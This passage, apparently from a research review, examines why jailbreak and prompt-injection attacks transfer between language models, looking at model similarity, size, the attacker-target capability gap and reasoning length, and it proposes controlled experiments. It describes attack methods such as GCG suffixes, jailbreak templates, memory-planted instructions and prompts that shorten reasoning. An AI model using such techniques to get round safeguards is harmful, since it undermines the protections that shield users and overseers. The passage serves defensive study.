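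An attack built for one model may not transfer to others in the same family. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) evolved attacks against four generations of Google's Gemma. The attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were built for and 1.4% to 7.9% on the others. An earlier version of the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which put transfer at 14% to 52%. Some studies may therefore report different transfer rates because they judge success differently.

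Attacks in ordinary language seem to transfer between models better than GCG strings. Xu and colleagues found the highest average transfer, about 43%, for an attack that exploits compliant openings. Two attacks that reword the request also transferred well. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports about 90% transfer in both directions between Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek R1 on one set of questions, but much less between Qwen2.5-Max and OpenAI's o4-mini.

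Attacks also tend to transfer better from robust models to weak ones than the other way round. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analysed a public competition in which 44 attacks had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. These attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Selection explains at least some of this difference, because only strong attacks beat a strong model. A tester who develops attacks on a weak model and tries them on a strong one will therefore tend to overestimate the strong model's robustness.

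An attack may fail to transfer between models for reasons other than refusal. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) planted instructions in the long-term memory of AI agents, tuning the instructions on GPT-5-mini and then testing them unchanged on GPT-5. With one type of memory software, the success rate fell only from 80% to 70%, but with another it fell from 85% to zero. The paper attributes the larger drop to that software's need for precisely formatted injections.

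### Similar representations

If a prompt works by exploiting the way a model represents text internally, it should transfer best between models with similar representations. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and drew ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge using the StrongREJECT rubric scored the answers from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength was its average score on the source model, and it succeeded on the target model if its best score was at least 0.5.

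They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in one model, did the same in the second model, and compared the lists. If the lists share x prompts on average, the similarity is

x / (200 − x).

Two models that share 50 of 100 neighbours have a similarity of 0.33.

For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. They used AUROC, the chance that a prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than one that fails. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but AUROC varied widely among dissimilar pairs. The trend was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. A high AUROC doesn't mean that most attacks transfer, because it measures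 only whether strength on the source ranks the prompts that succeed on the target above those that fail.

Similar models also tend to share data and developers, so the researchers changed similarity directly. They fine-tuned a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with 5,120 of the student's own refusals. The teacher never received a harmful request. With Gemma 2 27B as teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to 59. In all three pairs tested, attacks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher after the fine-tuning. GCG suffixes built on the fine-tuned student also transferred better than those built on the original.

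This is better evidence than the correlation, but the extra refusals may have made the student harder to attack, and the competition results suggest that attacks on such models transfer better anyway. Training a second student on the same refusals, but with harmless answers from an unrelated model, would separate the two explanations.

Other work links transfer to a model's activations. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the activations of Llama 2 7B to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to a new fine-tuned version of the model, with an accuracy of about 75% or more. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the best predictor of a suffix's transfer was how far it pushed activations away from the refusal direction.

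### Size within a family

Findings on model size conflict, even among studies that compare models from one family. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, found that attack success fell steeply as model size increased. He sent each model 400 harmful requests, first plain and then inside published jailbreak templates.

| Model | Parameters | Plain | In templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
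| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% |

The templates multiplied the odds of a successful attack, p / (1 − p), by between 6 and 18 on all 12 models Pal tested. Most of the difference between small and large models disappeared after a plausible correction for judge errors. The templates added far more percentage points to the success rate on small models, 59 for the smallest Qwen and 11 for the largest, but small models also had higher success rates without the templates.

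Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral show that size is a poor guide to attack success across model families. Even within families, Pal's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because he ran the smaller models with compressed weights on a free Google cloud service and the larger ones through commercial services, with different sampling settings. He points out that running one model both ways would have been the decisive check.

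Other results show no simple trend with model size. In *JailBound* (2026), the middle-sized versions of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma were the most vulnerable. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between model size and attack success, but with seven models this could be chance. HarmBench's original tests found no link between size and attack success within model families.

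Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that the effect of model size varied by task, which may reconcile some of these findings. They fine-tuned models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families to classify text, without safety training, and attacked them with GCG. They attacked only examples that a model had classified correctly, so that its ordinary errors would not count as successful attacks. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% on the smallest Pythia model to under 20% on the largest. On spam detection, it rose between the 124-million and 6.7-billion-parameter versions, and on a task about word lengths, size made no difference.

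Attacks meant to make safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5 comply with harmful requests succeeded steadily less often as model size increased. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example. When they trained classifiers on adversarial examples, the larger ones needed fewer examples to become robust, though they needed more computation. The Qwen comparison also changed the task from classification to conversation, so it can't prove the explanation by itself. If their explanation is right, the effect of size depends on how much safety training a model gets, and we should expect studies of differently trained model families to disagree about it.

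Ability can also make a model more vulnerable, as Zhu and colleagues found with ciphers that only the stronger models could decode.

### The gap between attacker and target

When a language model writes the attacks, their success also depends on that model's ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They first fine-tuned the attackers not to refuse. Each attacker then used four methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the best method.

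They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. If a and t are the attacker's and target's scores, the capability gap is

δ = log[a / (1 − a)] − log[t / (1 − t)].

They fitted a separate curve for each target. The median curve was

log[ASR / (1 − ASR)] = 1.73 × δ − 0.79.

By this formula, an attacker that scores 60% on the exam would succeed on about 65% of requests to a target that scores 40%, 31% to one that scores 60%, and 8% to one that scores 80%. The success rate falls sharply as the target overtakes the attacker. The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models also predicted results fairly well on leading closed models, which were not used in the fit.

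Four early Llama models (the Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B) were much more robust than their exam scores implied, and the median curve leaves them out. Heavy safety training probably explains their robustness. It may also explain part of the general trend, because developers' newer models are both more capable and more thoroughly trained to refuse. The study didn't vary capability and safety training separately.

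Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast that human testers will become less effective. They assumed that a person would score 89.8% on the exam, which implies a success rate of 31% against an equally able model and 11% against one that scores 95%. The forecast treats people as language models limited to four existing methods, but real testers learn from each other and can work in large groups.

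An exam score is also an imperfect measure of attacking skill. Attackers' success correlated more with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with their scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues note that a weak model specially trained to attack could do better than its exam score predicts, and OpenAI has since trained a specialist attacker, GPT-Red. For general models, Hofer and colleagues got a large gain in 2026 when they replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as TAP's attacking model, which is consistent with the trend.

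### More time to reason

Reasoning models can use more or less computation for a chain of thought before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, published by OpenAI in January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues changed only this amount when they attacked o1-preview and o1-mini. They did not first train the models to resist the attacks. In many of the tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

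| Attack | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|
| Many examples of obeying the attacker, on arithmetic | Success fell towards zero |
| Instructions planted in a web page | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Optimised vectors in place of tokens (white-box), on arithmetic | Success usually fell, but enough vectors still worked |
| Known jailbreaks on harmful requests | Robustness rose almost steadily |
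| Harmful requests freely reworded by an attacking model | Little or no effect |

A little reasoning sometimes helped the attacker. One attack tried to make o1-mini output seven times the correct answer, but the model couldn't calculate that with almost no reasoning, so the attack failed until the model had enough time to do so.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute the failure on reworded requests to ambiguity. The attacking model usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, and OpenAI's policy often allowed the resulting question. The judge still counted an informative answer as a successful attack, because it compared the answer with the original harmful request. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule only when it is clear what the rule forbids.

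Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they were attacking. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three in between. The researchers then tried each level's successful prompts on the other levels. These prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Some of that gap may come from selection, since the prompts tried at the lowest level had all succeeded at more robust settings, and those tried at the highest had all succeeded at weaker ones.

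Later studies found similar but limited benefits in other models. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) showed that smaller open models also gained from longer reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that the gain was larger for models that were already robust, and that model size did not explain the difference. In Hofer and colleagues' 2026 transfer tests, suffixes had modestly lower success rates against the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B than against the ordinary version (21.7% versus 24.4%, and 22.3% versus 29.6%).

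### How reasoning can help an attacker

An attacker can try to shorten a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a "think less" prompt that shortened o1-mini's reasoning and made other attacks more successful, though it worked less well on o1-preview. The provider can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

At every setting but the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest chains of thought than on typical cases. The researchers suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker could provoke deliberately. But a confusing attack might cause both the long reasoning and the failure, so this result doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the attacks to succeed.

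Longer reasoning is a clearer disadvantage if attackers can read the chain of thought. Wu and colleagues found that robustness then fell consistently as reasoning got longer. A longer text is more likely to contain something harmful, even if the final answer is always a refusal. Whether longer reasoning makes a system safer therefore depends partly on whether the provider hides it.

*Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) evolved prompts against the reasoning of xAI's Grok 3. Given up to ten tries, the best prompt succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on five other models that the paper classes as non-reasoning. This high transfer rate suggests that the prompt doesn't depend on a weakness peculiar to reasoning models.

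### Changing one cause at a time

Comparisons between finished models usually change several things at once:

| Possible cause | How it gets confused with others | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Testers run small models locally and large ones through a service | Run every size on the same software, at the same numerical precision |
| Training data | Two training runs on the same data give different models | Train several models on each data set |
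| Safety training | Newer and larger models often get more of it | Give every base model the same safety training |
| Decoding settings | Default temperatures differ | Use one temperature and one number of answers |
| Outside filters | Closed services don't reveal them | Test the bare model, then add the filter |

Filters are the hardest factor for outside researchers to account for. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) measured 21% transfer from open to closed models, but notes that undisclosed input filters make it hard to tell how safe the models themselves are. Meade and colleagues said little about closed models for the same reason.

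*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* comes closest to a controlled experiment on training. It started with three separately trained base models for each of 25 pre-training datasets. Each base model went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models with one billion parameters each. The researchers tested them all on the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts, drew 20 answers to each prompt from each model, and calculated how closely each pair of models agreed on which prompts worked.

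| What two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| Only the pre-training data | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Which prompts break a model depends much more on the particular pre-training run than on the data. When the researchers repeated one run with the same data, order and starting weights, tiny hardware-level differences lowered the correlation to 0.844. Out of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs with the same base model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data.

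For the overall success rate, by contrast, the data accounted for about 49% of the variation between models, the pre-training run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, though all three estimates are uncertain. A single model's rate typically differed from the average for its data by 3.4 percentage points. The margin of error on the difference between two data sets is therefore about 10 points with one model each, and between 5 and 6 points with three base models each. These figures come from small models and from a judge that missed many refusals, but they are a reason to be wary of explaining a gap of a few points between any two models.

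A similar experiment could cover the other causes:

1. Choose a model family with public training data, and train at least three base models at each of several sizes.
2. Give them all the same safety training. Fix the requests, decoding settings and number of attempts, and check the judge against human labels for each model.
3. Attack every model in two ways, with prompts built on one reference model and with a new search on the model itself. If only the reference prompts fail, the model is different from the reference but not necessarily more robust.
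4. Change one thing, such as the size, the safety data, the temperature, the length of reasoning or an added filter, and repeat both attacks.
5. Fine-tune a copy of each model to remove its refusals and send it the same prompts. If the copy fails too, the model probably can't understand the prompt.
6. Change causes in pairs as well.

The last step is necessary because causes can interact. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time on a small model without safety training. Making the model larger leaves the rate at 60%, and giving the small model safety training lowers it to 50%. Adding these effects would give 50% for a large model with safety training. But if larger models learn more from each safety example, as Howe and colleagues suggest, the actual rate could be 15%, and only testing that combination would show it.
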